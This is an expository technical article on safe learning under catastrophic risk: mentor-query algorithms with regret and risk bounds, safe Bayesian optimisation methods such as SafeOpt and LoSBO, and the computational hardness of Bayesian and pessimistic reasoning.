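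### Why similarity alone is not enough

Local generalization does not solve the problem by itself. In the worst case described earlier, where each section of a line has its own safe action, a learner that makes few queries is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even though local generalization holds, the states are random, and the risks never change.

The example needs too many sections for the learner to query each one, but few enough that each is wide and errors are dangerous. With as many sections as steps, each would be so narrow that a wrong action would carry a risk of at most L/(2T). For L = 1, a learner that was wrong every time would still avoid catastrophe with a probability of about 61%. With fewer sections than queries, the learner could ask in each one.

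A mentor's policy that assigns unrelated actions to that many sections must be very complicated. The *VC dimension* of a set of policies, a standard measure of complexity, is the largest number of states on which policies in the set can produce every possible combination of two actions. In this example, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows with T. The positive results require a set of policies whose complexity does not grow.

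Simplicity without local generalization is not enough either. Suppose that any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, and that the mentor takes action 1 inside one interval of the line and action 0 everywhere else. The set of all such policies has a VC dimension of only 2, because an interval can pick out any subset of two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one.

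If the line is divided into 30,000 equal sections and the interval is hidden in one of them, a robot that makes 1,000 queries in a million steps has at most a 1 in 30 chance of finding it by asking. The robot will pass through the hidden section about 33 times. It fails there if it always takes action 0, and if it takes action 1 in a section it has not queried, it has almost certainly picked the wrong section. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about 3%, while the mentor's is 100%. Plaut and colleagues prove that the robot's chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero as T grows, for any algorithm whose number of queries is sublinear in T.

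### A corridor with one turning point

Together, the two assumptions make safe learning possible. The earlier paper includes an algorithm for one dimension that is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the robot's state is its position in a corridor of length 1, and the mentor's policy divides the corridor into at most K stretches with one action each. For example, K is 2 if the mentor drives forward up to some point and turns back beyond it.

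The robot divides the corridor into g equal buckets. It queries the mentor the first time it enters a bucket and repeats the answer on later visits. After T/g visits to the same bucket, it splits the bucket in half and asks again in any half that contains no earlier query.

A repeated answer can be wrong only if the bucket contains a turning point, where the mentor's action changes. Each wrong action in such a bucket adds at most L/g to the risk, because the bucket has length 1/g. The robot takes at most T/g wrong actions before it splits the bucket. After each split, it can take the same number of wrong actions again, but the most risk each can add is halved, so the total for each turning point is at most 2LT/g². The paper bounds the overall added risk by 2LKT/g² and the number of queries by 5g.

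For L = 1, K = 2, a million steps and 20,000 buckets, the robot makes at most 100,000 queries, or 10% of its steps, and its chance of catastrophe is at most one percentage point higher than the mentor's. For 100 million steps and a million buckets, these limits fall to 5% and 0.04 percentage points. Both limits keep falling as the planned run gets longer. The robot does not need to know L or K, and the bounds hold even if an adversary chooses every position.

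### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

For states with more coordinates, the 2026 paper combines a *default learner*, which predicts what the mentor would do, with a check on whether it is safe to act on the prediction. Each step goes as follows:

1. The default learner proposes an action for the current state.
2. The robot searches its stored answers for the nearest state in which the mentor took that same action.
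3. If that state is within a distance ε, the robot takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, it queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state and the answer.

The robot also queries at random on a fraction k/T of all steps, to train the default learner.

The search must include only answers that match the proposed action. Suppose ε is half a metre, and the mentor has told the robot to drive on at the 3-metre mark and to turn back at 3.6 metres. The robot is now at 3.9 metres, and the default learner proposes driving on. The nearest stored answer is 0.3 metres away, but it was to turn back, so it is no evidence that driving on is safe. The nearest answer to drive on is 0.9 metres away, which is more than ε, so the robot asks the mentor.

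If the robot follows a proposal, the familiarity check ensures that the mentor took the same action in a situation within ε of the current one. By local generalization, the action adds at most Lε to the risk, even if the mentor would do something else here. The total added risk is therefore at most Lε times the number of wrong proposals, and the default learner limits that number.

The default learner can be an ordinary algorithm from *online learning*, the field that studies predictions made one at a time with feedback in between. In the version in the 2026 paper, the learner keeps a weight on each of a finite set of policies and proposes each action with probability equal to the share of the total weight on policies that choose it. When the mentor answers a random query, the learner multiplies the weight of every policy whose action differs from the mentor's by 1/e, or about 0.37. With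 more than two actions, the robot can run one copy of the algorithm per action, each predicting whether the mentor would take that action.

For this to work, the robot must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and the set must be simple in one of two senses. It may have a finite VC dimension, as long as the states are not too predictable, meaning that no group of states is more than a fixed number of times as likely as under some baseline distribution. Alternatively, it may have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits the number of mistakes an adversary can force. A finite Littlestone dimension is a stricter requirement than a finite VC dimension. For example, the set of policies of the form "drive on up to some point, then turn back" has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

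Online learning needs these same conditions even when nothing can go badly wrong. On a conference slide, Plaut and colleagues summarise their position that if a set of policies is learnable without catastrophic risk, it is also learnable with that risk, given a mentor and the ability to transfer knowledge between similar inputs.

### Three reductions

The proof consists of three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

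The easiest problem is to predict the mentor's action when the mentor reveals it after every step. If the mentor's policy is in the known set, the number of mistakes a good algorithm makes grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The first reduction handles a mentor who answers only k of T steps, chosen at random. The answered steps are a fair sample of all steps, so the bound on mistakes over the whole run is T/k times the bound for the answered steps. With 32,000 answers in a million steps, T/k is about 31.

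The logarithm matters because, without the assumption that the mentor's policy is in the set, typical bounds grow with √T, where T is the number of steps. The first reduction then gives a bound of at least √T mistakes, so ε would have to be smaller than 1/√T to keep the total risk small. In two or more dimensions, the bound on the queries needed to cover the space at that distance would be at least T, which is no better than asking on every step.

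The second reduction, the familiarity check, turns a learner that makes few mistakes into one that avoids catastrophe. The third, and most surprising, goes from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. A robot can avoid falling down the stairs by standing still at the top, but then it delivers no parcels. Yet Plaut and colleagues prove that the same algorithm, unchanged, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

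This is because the algorithm observes only states and the mentor's answers, never risks or rewards. It therefore behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, and its guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. One could even define a catastrophe as failing to move further along the corridor. A robot that stood still where the mentor drives on would do badly by that definition, so an algorithm with the guarantee cannot often make the robot stand still there.

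If we choose any set of states for each step, we can define the "chance of avoiding catastrophe" as the probability that the next state falls in that step's set. The guarantee is that, over the whole run, the robot's actions lower these probabilities by at most B in total compared with the mentor's actions, where B is the bound on total added risk. Since this holds for every choice of sets, the probability that the robot is in any given set of states at any given time is within B of the mentor's.

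The robot can earn less reward than the mentor by ending up in worse states or by taking worse actions in the states it reaches. In Heaven or Hell, almost all the loss comes from being in worse states, because no action helps once the robot is in Hell. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, being in different states lowers the robot's reward by at most B per step, or T·B over the run. If the reward also satisfies local generalization, worse actions lower it by at most another B over the run, so the total loss is at most (T + 1)·B. For B = 0.001 and 10,000 steps, that is about 10 units of reward out of a possible 10,000.

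The total risk B must itself go to zero as T grows, because the reduction multiplies B by T and the regret has to be sublinear. A second version of the paper's result allows rewards to vary abruptly between similar states, so only the probabilities of the next state have to satisfy local generalization. This version bounds the reward lost to worse actions by the number of mistakes, which is small enough to keep the regret sublinear.

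### The cost of each extra dimension

The designer has to choose ε and k. A smaller ε makes each mistake cheaper, but the robot finds fewer states familiar and asks more often. A larger k means fewer mistakes but more random queries. Plaut and colleagues choose

ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the state dimension. The rest follows by arithmetic, leaving out constants and logarithms.

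**Queries to cover the space.** Among the states that the robot stored when the default learner's proposal was right, any two with the same action are more than ε apart. Otherwise, the robot would have followed the proposal the second time instead of asking. Balls of radius ε/2 around states with the same action therefore do not overlap, and a bounded region in n dimensions has room for only about ε^(−n) of them. With the chosen ε, this allows about T^(n/(n+1)) queries. Queries after a wrong proposal add no more than the number of mistakes.

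**Mistakes.** The default learner makes about T/k = T^(1/(2n+2)) of them.

**Added risk.** Each mistake adds about ε, so the total is ε·T/k = T^(−1/(2n+2)), which goes to zero as T grows.

**Lost reward.** Multiplying the added risk by T gives T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

**All queries.** The random queries outnumber those that cover the space, since (2n+1)/(2n+2) is larger than n/(n+1). The total therefore also grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

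In one dimension with a million steps, ε is 0.001. The robot needs about 1,000 queries to cover the line and about 32,000 random queries. It makes about 32 mistakes. If L is 1, each mistake raises the risk by at most 0.001, for a total of at most about 3%. The next table shows how the query bound changes with more coordinates. The row for n = 6 is for the delivery robot.

| State dimension n | Query bound | Queries in 1,000,000 steps | Steps needed for a query rate of 1% |
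|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 32,000 | 10^8 |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | 10^12 |
| 6 | T^(13/14) | 373,000 | 10^28 |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 534,000 | 10^44 |
| 100 | T^(201/202) | 934,000 | 10^404 |

The last column comes from setting the query rate T^(−1/(2n+2)) equal to 0.01, which gives T = 10^(4n+4). Each extra coordinate multiplies the required number of steps by 10,000. A robot that makes a thousand decisions per second would reach 10^8 steps in 28 hours. Reaching 10^28 steps would take it more than 20 million times the age of the universe.

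The safety guarantee weakens just as much, because the same formula gives both the query rate and the added risk. With ten coordinates and a million steps, the robot may ask on 53% of its steps, and the bound on its added chance of catastrophe is also 53%. Even with that much supervision, the guarantee offers almost no assurance, because ε has grown to 0.28 and the robot treats quite distant states as familiar.

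The constants can make this worse. The bound on added risk is proportional to L, and the number of queries needed to cover the space is proportional to the n-th power of the region's diameter. With ten coordinates, spreading the states over ten units instead of one multiplies that number by 10^10. These are upper bounds, though, and a robot may do much better in a particular building. Slightly different choices of ε and k would lower the exponent to 2n/(2n+1), but reaching a query rate of 1% with ten coordinates would still take 10^42 steps.

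The poor regret rate does not seem to come from irreversibility. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012 for learners that can recover from every error. Learning safely with a mentor's help thus has the same rate as Ortner and Ryabko's method has without any danger. This is encouraging for safety, but the rate is poor in both cases.

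### What the approach offers in return

The guarantees apply to runs of finite length and come with rates, which Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent lacks. They also cover infinitely many states. Kosoy's delegative learner has rates, but it assumes a finite set of states, and its regret bound grows in proportion to their number. However, its guarantee is relative to the best possible policy, while the guarantee for Plaut and colleagues' learner is relative only to the mentor. If the mentor always takes the slow route, the robot can do so forever and still satisfy the guarantee.

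The learner needs no prior over environments. In the model that covers only catastrophe avoidance, an adversary may choose the states and even change the risks from one step to the next. The 2026 paper describes its main result as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward while needing less and less help in an unknown, unbounded and dangerous environment that nobody can reset.

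The learner also does not need to know L or how states correspond to points in space, as long as something supplies the distances. This helps a designer more than it helps someone who has to approve the robot, because nobody can calculate the bound on the algorithm's risk without L. In the one-dimensional example, the added risk was about 3% for L = 1, but it would be 63% for L = 20. The pessimistic agent has the same problem with the prior weight of the true world-model. The designer must still know the encoding's state dimension n, because the choice of ε depends on it.

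Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is "not ready for practical usage". The obstacles they list include bounds that are barely sublinear when n is large, the large amount of computation needed to cover the set of policies, and the need for perfect distances. The algorithm also assumes that the robot observes its state completely, so it does not apply to a robot that cannot see what is behind a door.

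They would also like the learner to depend less on a mentor, who may not always be available. One idea is for it to learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as when someone who has recovered from serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Their current model doesn't allow this, because the learner learns only from the mentor's answers.

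## What kernel methods gain from smoothness

Lipschitz continuity limits only how steep a function can be. Even if two measurements show a gentle slope, the function may still drop at the maximum rate just beyond the second one. Kernel methods also assume that the function is smooth, meaning that its slope changes gradually, so a few measurements give more information about nearby points. Most of these methods don't use a mentor. The learner starts from settings known to be safe and measures for itself how close each new setting comes to danger.

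### From measurements to an error band

Suppose the delivery robot has to stop near the top of a staircase, and its owner wants it to approach faster. Let x be the extra speed in metres per second, and let f(x) be the margin, the distance in metres between the robot and the edge when it stops. A margin below 0 means a fall. The robot can measure the margin at a given speed only by trying that speed.

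A *kernel* k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. The *squared-exponential kernel* is exp(−(x − x′)²/(2l²)), where the length scale l determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. With l = 1, two speeds that differ by 0.4 have a similarity of 0.92, and two that differ by 2 have a similarity of 0.14. A *Gaussian process* treats the unknown margins as random numbers with a joint normal distribution and uses the kernel as their covariance. In this example, before the robot takes any measurements, every margin has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

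After some measurements, listed in y, the Gaussian process gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every speed:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)

Here K is the table of kernel scores between the measured speeds, k(x) lists the scores between x and each measured speed, λ is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. For a single exact measurement y₁ at x₁, the formulas reduce to μ(x) = k(x, x₁)·y₁ and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, x₁)². Close to x₁, the prediction μ is nearly y₁ and the standard deviation σ is nearly 0. As x moves far from x₁, μ returns to 0 and σ to 1. The error band runs from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where β is a number that somebody has to choose.

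### SafeOpt in two steps

Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced the SafeOpt algorithm in 2015. It is a form of *Bayesian optimisation*, which uses such a band to search for the best input of an unknown function. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop that SafeOpt repeats. The algorithm computes the band and adds inputs to the safe set if their worst-case value stays above a threshold. It then tests the input with the widest band among the safe inputs that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set.

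Suppose the robot considers speeds in steps of 0.1, its measurements are exact, β is 2 and the threshold is a margin of 0. The robot first tests its usual speed, x = 0, which is known to be safe, and measures a margin of 1. It then predicts a margin of 0.92 at x = 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the worst case there is 0.15. At x = 0.5, the worst case is just below 0. The safe set therefore ends at 0.4, where the band is widest, so the robot tests that speed next and measures a margin of 0.9.

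| Extra speed | Worst-case margin after the test at 0 | Worst-case margin after the test at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | −0.06 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | −0.82 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | −0.98 | −0.13 |

The safe set now extends to 0.9. The second test added five speeds, one more than the first, because the two measurements give a slope, and under this kernel the slope cannot change abruptly.

The original algorithm also uses a known Lipschitz constant, L. To bound the value at a new input, it takes the worst case at a safe input and subtracts L times the distance between the two. The example follows a simpler version, popular in robotics, that relies only on the confidence band. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to several safety constraints that are separate from performance. The separation matters because a controller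 can track its target well on average and still overshoot dangerously. They used the method to tune a drone with four propellers.

SafeOpt can only reach inputs that a chain of safe steps connects to its starting set. If the robot skids at extra speeds between 1.2 and 1.5 but not above, SafeOpt will never find the faster safe speeds. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) adds that with a poor starting set and a cautious band, the algorithm may never leave the region where it began.

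SafeOpt also requires a measurable change before danger occurs. The robot can learn from a margin of 0.9 because margins shrink before they become negative. In Heaven or Hell, nothing measurable changes before the fatal action, so SafeOpt has nothing to extrapolate from.

### Getting back to safety

If a speed works poorly, the robot can return to its usual speed on the next run, but it cannot always return from a place it has driven to. For example, a ramp may be safe to drive down but too steep to climb, and every other way out from the bottom may be dangerous.

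Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause extended SafeOpt to such problems in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016). As before, the learner certifies a state only if its worst-case safety value is above the threshold. It must also be able to reach the state from the already certified set and return to that set, using only states that pass the safety test. A robot following this rule would not enter the ramp until it had certified a way back. With probability at least 1 − δ, the certified set never includes a state that the same rules would exclude if the learner knew the safety function exactly.

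To plan its return, the algorithm must know in advance where each action leads. Only the safety of the states is unknown. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), a follow-up by the same three researchers, reduces exploration by checking only states that matter to a separate decision-making algorithm.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) divides later work into methods that guarantee safety and optimality and methods that scale to large problems. Some of the guarantees require a convenient environment. MASE, for example, relies on an emergency stop that can in effect freeze the system in any state. A robot at the top of a staircase may have such a stop, but a drone in flight does not.

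### How much there is to learn

The *information gain* γ_T measures how much T measurements can reveal about the unknown function. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, define it as

γ_T = max ½ log det(I + K/λ),

where the maximum is over all choices of T inputs and K is their table of kernel scores. With λ = 0.01 and the robot's kernel, the first measurement yields 2.3 units of information. A second one at the same speed adds 0.3, one at a speed 0.4 away adds 1.4, and one very far away adds the full 2.3. The smoother the function, the more the measurements overlap and the more slowly γ_T grows.

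For several algorithms, regret grows no faster than roughly √(γ_T·T). If γ_T is as large as T, so is this bound, and it guarantees nothing. How fast γ_T grows depends on the kernel and on the number of input coordinates, d. In SafeOpt these coordinates are usually controller settings, so d can differ from the state dimension n.

For the squared-exponential kernel, Srinivas and colleagues prove a rate of (log T)^(d+1). The *Matérn kernel* allows rougher functions, and its smoothness parameter ν is smaller the rougher they are. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) improved the Matérn rate to T^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound. The table uses ν = 2.5 and leaves out constants, which may themselves depend on d.

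| d | Squared-exponential rate at T = 1,000,000 | Run length beyond which that rate is below T | Matérn rate at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,600 | 93 | 52 |
| 6 | 96 million | 2 × 10^9 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^17 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 10^58 | 3 × 10^125 | 285,000 |

With two coordinates, the squared-exponential rate gives a useful bound after about a hundred steps. With ten, a million steps are far too few, because the rate still exceeds T by a factor of 3.5 million. Srinivas and colleagues write that the smoothness "effectively combats the curse of dimensionality", since d appears only as an exponent of log T. This is correct in the limit as T grows, but with 50 coordinates no robot will run long enough to benefit.

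The Matérn rate always stays below T, but with 50 coordinates the bound on average regret is still 0.53 after a million steps, which is little help if performance ranges from 0 to 1. The squared-exponential kernel is smoother but has worse numbers because its formula is a poor guide until T is enormous, not because smoother functions are harder to learn.

A learner that can assume smoothness still needs far fewer steps than one that can assume only Lipschitz continuity. For the Lipschitz case, Srinivas and colleagues cite a regret of at least order T^((d+1)/(d+2)). At that rate, bringing average regret down to 0.1 takes 10^4 steps with two coordinates, 10^12 with ten and 10^52 with 50. At the Matérn rate, it takes about 630, 10^6 and 10^22 steps. Each extra coordinate multiplies the number of steps by about 2.5 instead of ten. The growth is still exponential, but smoothness makes a problem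 with ten coordinates feasible.

Dimension also affects the error band. In the proof that SafeOpt researchers most often use, Fiedler and colleagues report, the band is valid with probability 1 − δ if

β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))),

where B is a bound on the function's *norm*, a measure of how strongly it varies relative to the kernel, R is the size of the noise, and γ is the information gain so far. Take B = 2, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. With γ = 52, as in the table's first row, β is about 3. With γ = 10,000, it is about 16, and a margin of 1 at one speed then certifies only speeds within 0.06 of it, where β = 2 certified those within 0.47.

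SafeOpt stays safe in any number of dimensions as long as its confidence band is valid, but adding dimensions may widen the band so much that the algorithm can hardly explore. For the mentor-based learner of Plaut and colleagues, adding dimensions weakens the safety bound itself.

### A number nobody knows

The formula for β needs B, and Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive it from what an engineer would realistically know. The norm has many mathematical descriptions, but none turns knowledge about a robot into a number. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the proven formula with a rule of thumb, such as setting β to 2, 3 or 4, which voids the safety guarantee.

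To see whether it matters in practice, they generated 100 one-dimensional functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function. The last row is for their own algorithm, LoSBO, and the last column gives the final result as a share of the possible gain over the safety threshold.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with a safety violation | The same, for the worst function | Final result |
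|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The rule of thumb made SafeOpt unsafe on some functions. A designer could pick a very large B to be careful, but then most runs would never get started. If a violation would destroy the robot, the designer cannot find a good β by trial and error, because the first trials already have to be safe.

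LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe input to test, not to determine which inputs are safe. After measuring y at some input, LoSBO adds to the safe set every input x for which y − E − L·d is at least the threshold, where E is the largest possible measurement error and d is the distance from x to the measured input. In the robot example, with L = 2 and no error, the first test would certify speeds up to 0.5 and the second up to 0.85. The safety guarantee is then certain rather than just probable, and a badly chosen kernel can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

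The drawback is that LoSBO is not guaranteed to explore well. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores some functions poorly, although they did not find one in their experiments. They argue that engineers can judge L more easily than B because L is just a maximum slope. That is plausible for a stopping distance, but in the experiments they calculated L by evaluating each function on a fine grid and adding 10%. A robot cannot do this without trying the dangerous inputs too. LoSBO's lack of safety violations therefore shows how it performs when someone supplies a correct L.

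### Experiments with many settings

SafeOpt faces a separate obstacle because it checks inputs on a grid whose size is exponential in d. Fiedler and colleagues consider such algorithms impractical beyond about three dimensions. LoSBO's safe set is a collection of balls around tested inputs, so their alternative, LoS-GP-UCB, searches each ball without a grid. They tried it on standard test functions in two, six and ten dimensions.

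*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) avoids the large grid by searching along one line at a time. The algorithm draws a line through the best setting so far, runs SafeOpt on that line, and then picks a new line. The researchers used it to tune up to 40 settings of SwissFEL, a large X-ray laser in Switzerland. In about 15 minutes and 600 steps, the safe version reached a higher pulse energy than the experts' previous setting while keeping to its safety constraint.

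That constraint was a minimum pulse energy, which mattered to the laser's users. The operators also limit electron losses, but the loss monitors were unavailable for the test. So the experiment shows that the method can respect a constraint in a 40-dimensional space, but violating this constraint would not have been catastrophic.

In theory, the line search works because its error bound near a good setting, where the function is shaped like a bowl, contains only a polynomial factor in d. For the squared-exponential kernel this factor is about d^1.5, or about 250 with 40 settings. Finding the best setting in the whole space is much harder. If all 40 settings matter, halving the error in the global bound takes about 740,000 times as many lines. Searching along straight lines also works poorly on some safe sets. Kirschner and colleagues mention a U-shaped one that SafeOpt can explore but the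 line search cannot.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) applies an algorithm called HdSafeBO to problems with many more dimensions. The algorithm compresses the settings into fewer coordinates, searches near the best safe setting so far, and relaxes the safety requirement. In an experiment on artificial functions of 1,000 inputs, where only a 40-dimensional part mattered, SafeOpt could not expand its safe set at all. HdSafeBO made progress, but 19% of its tests were unsafe, compared with 22–23% for competing algorithms. In a simulation of a hand turning a bottle, HdSafeBO tuned a controller with 3,575 parameters after compressing them to 325.

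Wei and colleagues also used it to adjust an electrode array in the spinal cord of a paralysed patient. Control improved for seven of eight muscles. Over a month, three of 504 trials counted as unsafe because they caused large leg movements, though they caused no pain or injury. This case had only 17 inputs, and doctors' knowledge had already narrowed the range.

This medical result is impressive, but its safety guarantee is weak. HdSafeBO requires only that each test be safe with some chosen probability. Even at 99%, the chance that 504 independent tests are all safe could be as low as 0.6%. HdSafeBO's most optimistic rule treats an input as safe if the upper edge of a band lies above the threshold, and it can be used only when the required probability is below one half. A learner that must avoid catastrophe over a whole run needs the opposite kind of rule, which treats an input as safe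 only if the lower edge lies above the threshold.

Newer work has done more to extend optimisation than to extend safety guarantees. Jing, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, handle problems with up to 100 dimensions and prove a convergence rate that is polynomial in d. Their theorem concerns how close the search gets to a constrained optimum, and does not guarantee that the tests along the way are safe. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) keeps a high-probability safety guarantee for the tests. It replaces the Gaussian-process band with a different one, but like SafeOpt it must start from a known safe set. Such results are difficult to compare because the field has no standard benchmark problems for control, as Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) found in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller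 Tuning and Robot Learning*, a review of 110 studies on real hardware.

### A Gaussian process is also a prior

This family of methods uses both similarity and a prior. SafeOpt certifies new inputs because they resemble old ones, but its Gaussian process is also a prior over functions, and the formulas for μ and σ come from applying Bayes' rule to that prior. SafeOpt also uses the lower edge of the band much as the pessimistic agent uses the worst case in its top set.

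Srinivas and colleagues analyse both readings. In one, the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, so the prior is correct. In the other, the function is fixed and unknown, and the learner assumes only that its norm is finite. For the usual kernels, neither case includes the other, because a function drawn from the process is so rough that its norm is infinite with probability 1.

A Gaussian process prior covers infinitely many functions, yet the learner can update it exactly with ordinary matrix algebra. The number of operations in the standard method grows with the cube of the number of measurements. At a billion operations per second, a thousand measurements take about a second and a million take about 32 years. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, and the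 computation per step does not grow as data accumulate.

Kernel methods are convenient because they limit what a hypothesis can express. A standard kernel can encode the assumption that similar speeds give similar margins, but not the rule that a caretaker locks a door after every third delivery.

Like any prior, a Gaussian process can exclude the true function. Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt the correct norm but a length scale four times too long, which corresponds to a much smoother function than the real one. On one function, 943 of 10,000 runs violated the safety constraint. Engineers often adjust the length scale during the search, and theorists have only begun to work out what can be guaranteed in that case.

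## How hard Bayesian and pessimistic reasoning is to compute

A Gaussian process takes little computation to update because it can represent only a limited range of hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent considers hypotheses about anything a program can describe, including caretakers and locked doors. It has to update the posterior, calculate a policy's value in one world-model, and find the policy whose worst value over many world-models is highest. These three tasks are hard for different reasons, and a shortcut for one often doesn't make the others easier.

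Computer scientists call a method efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such a method. *NP* is the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with a sudoku, whether or not it can find one that quickly. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so an efficient method for even one would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

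### Updating a prior over all programs

The classic prior for the largest set of world-models that Cohen and Hutter suggest comes from Ray Solomonoff. It gives a string of observations x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output starts with x, and |p| is the program's length in bits.

No computer can calculate M exactly. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof. Suppose a program could calculate M. Another program could then use it to write a sequence of bits, choosing 0 whenever M gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. Each bit has a probability of at most one half under M, so the first t bits have a probability of at most 2^(−t). But because a program writes this sequence, it is one of the hypotheses in the prior and has some positive weight w. M therefore always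 gives the first t bits a probability of at least w, which is a contradiction once 2^(−t) falls below w. If w is 1/1,000, this happens after ten bits, because 2^(−10) is 1/1,024.

A computer can still approach the right answer by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's weight when its output appears. The resulting predictions are *limit computable*, which means they converge to the correct ones, but nobody can tell how far off they still are. A robot that currently puts the risk behind a door at 0.1% may raise it to 20% when one more slow program produces its output. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would subtract the possible error from the risk limit, but here the size of that error is unknown.

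Choosing actions adds another difficulty. AIXI, Hutter's ideal Bayesian agent, maximises expected reward under a prior of this kind over environments. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not even limit computable, partly because two actions may have exactly the same value and a computation may never establish that they are tied. An agent that settles for an action within ε of the best can avoid this problem, and with a suitable definition of value it becomes limit computable. If the environment is known and computable, planning to within ε is fully computable.

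Limiting each program's running time makes the reasoning computable, and the safety theorem for the pessimistic agent already assumes such limits, but the amount of computation required is still a problem.

### Updating a prior over combinations of facts

Many practical priors describe the world as a list of facts. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram with arrows pointing to each fact from those it depends on, and a table of probabilities for each fact. The 60 yes-or-no facts about the robot's building have 2^60 combinations, but if each fact depends on only two others, 60 tables of four rows describe the whole prior.

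Answering questions with such a network can still take exponential time. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference is NP-hard. A network can encode *satisfiability* (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions. Suppose that each of the 60 facts starts with a probability of one half, and that the caretaker has left 250 true notes, such as "the lift is broken, or the grey door leads to stairs, or the east corridor is open." The robot has to solve a SAT problem to find out whether there is any chance that the grey door leads to stairs.

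Approximation does not help in general. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to estimate a probability in a network to within a fixed error. According to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference*, this applies to any error below 0.5. Always answering 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5, so no efficient method can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than that. Huggins adds that random sampling does not help either, unless efficient randomised methods exist for all of NP. Estimating a probability to within a constant factor is harder still, and Roth showed in 1996 that it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a SAT problem.

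Some networks are much easier. Exact methods group the facts into overlapping clusters and list every combination within each cluster. The *treewidth* of a network is one less than the size of the largest cluster, when the facts are grouped to make that cluster as small as possible. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) describes a standard method whose running time is exponential in the treewidth but only linear in the size of the network. If the robot's 60 facts form a chain, each depending only on the one before, the treewidth is 1 and the clusters contain 236 combinations in total. With a treewidth of 20, the total is at most about 84 million, which a computer can still handle easily.

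Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, found another manageable case. Their earlier hardness result depends on conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. If the probability of each value changes by only a moderate factor as the facts it depends on change, a randomised method can estimate posteriors to within a constant factor in polynomial time. Huggins concludes that determinism is the main source of the difficulty.

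That is a problem for a learner that must account for traps, because the probability of leaving a trap is exactly 0. The method also weights random cases by how well they fit the observations, and these weights multiply with each observation. The echo behind the grey door was eight times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so after 30 such echoes the weights could differ by a factor of about 10^27. The method is therefore most useful when there are few observations.

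The pessimistic agent must also find the most probable hypotheses. In general, even approximating the single most probable combination of facts is intractable. Kwisthout (2015) gives conditions under which a computer can find it efficiently, for example when the treewidth is small, each fact has few possible values, and the most probable combination has a high probability.

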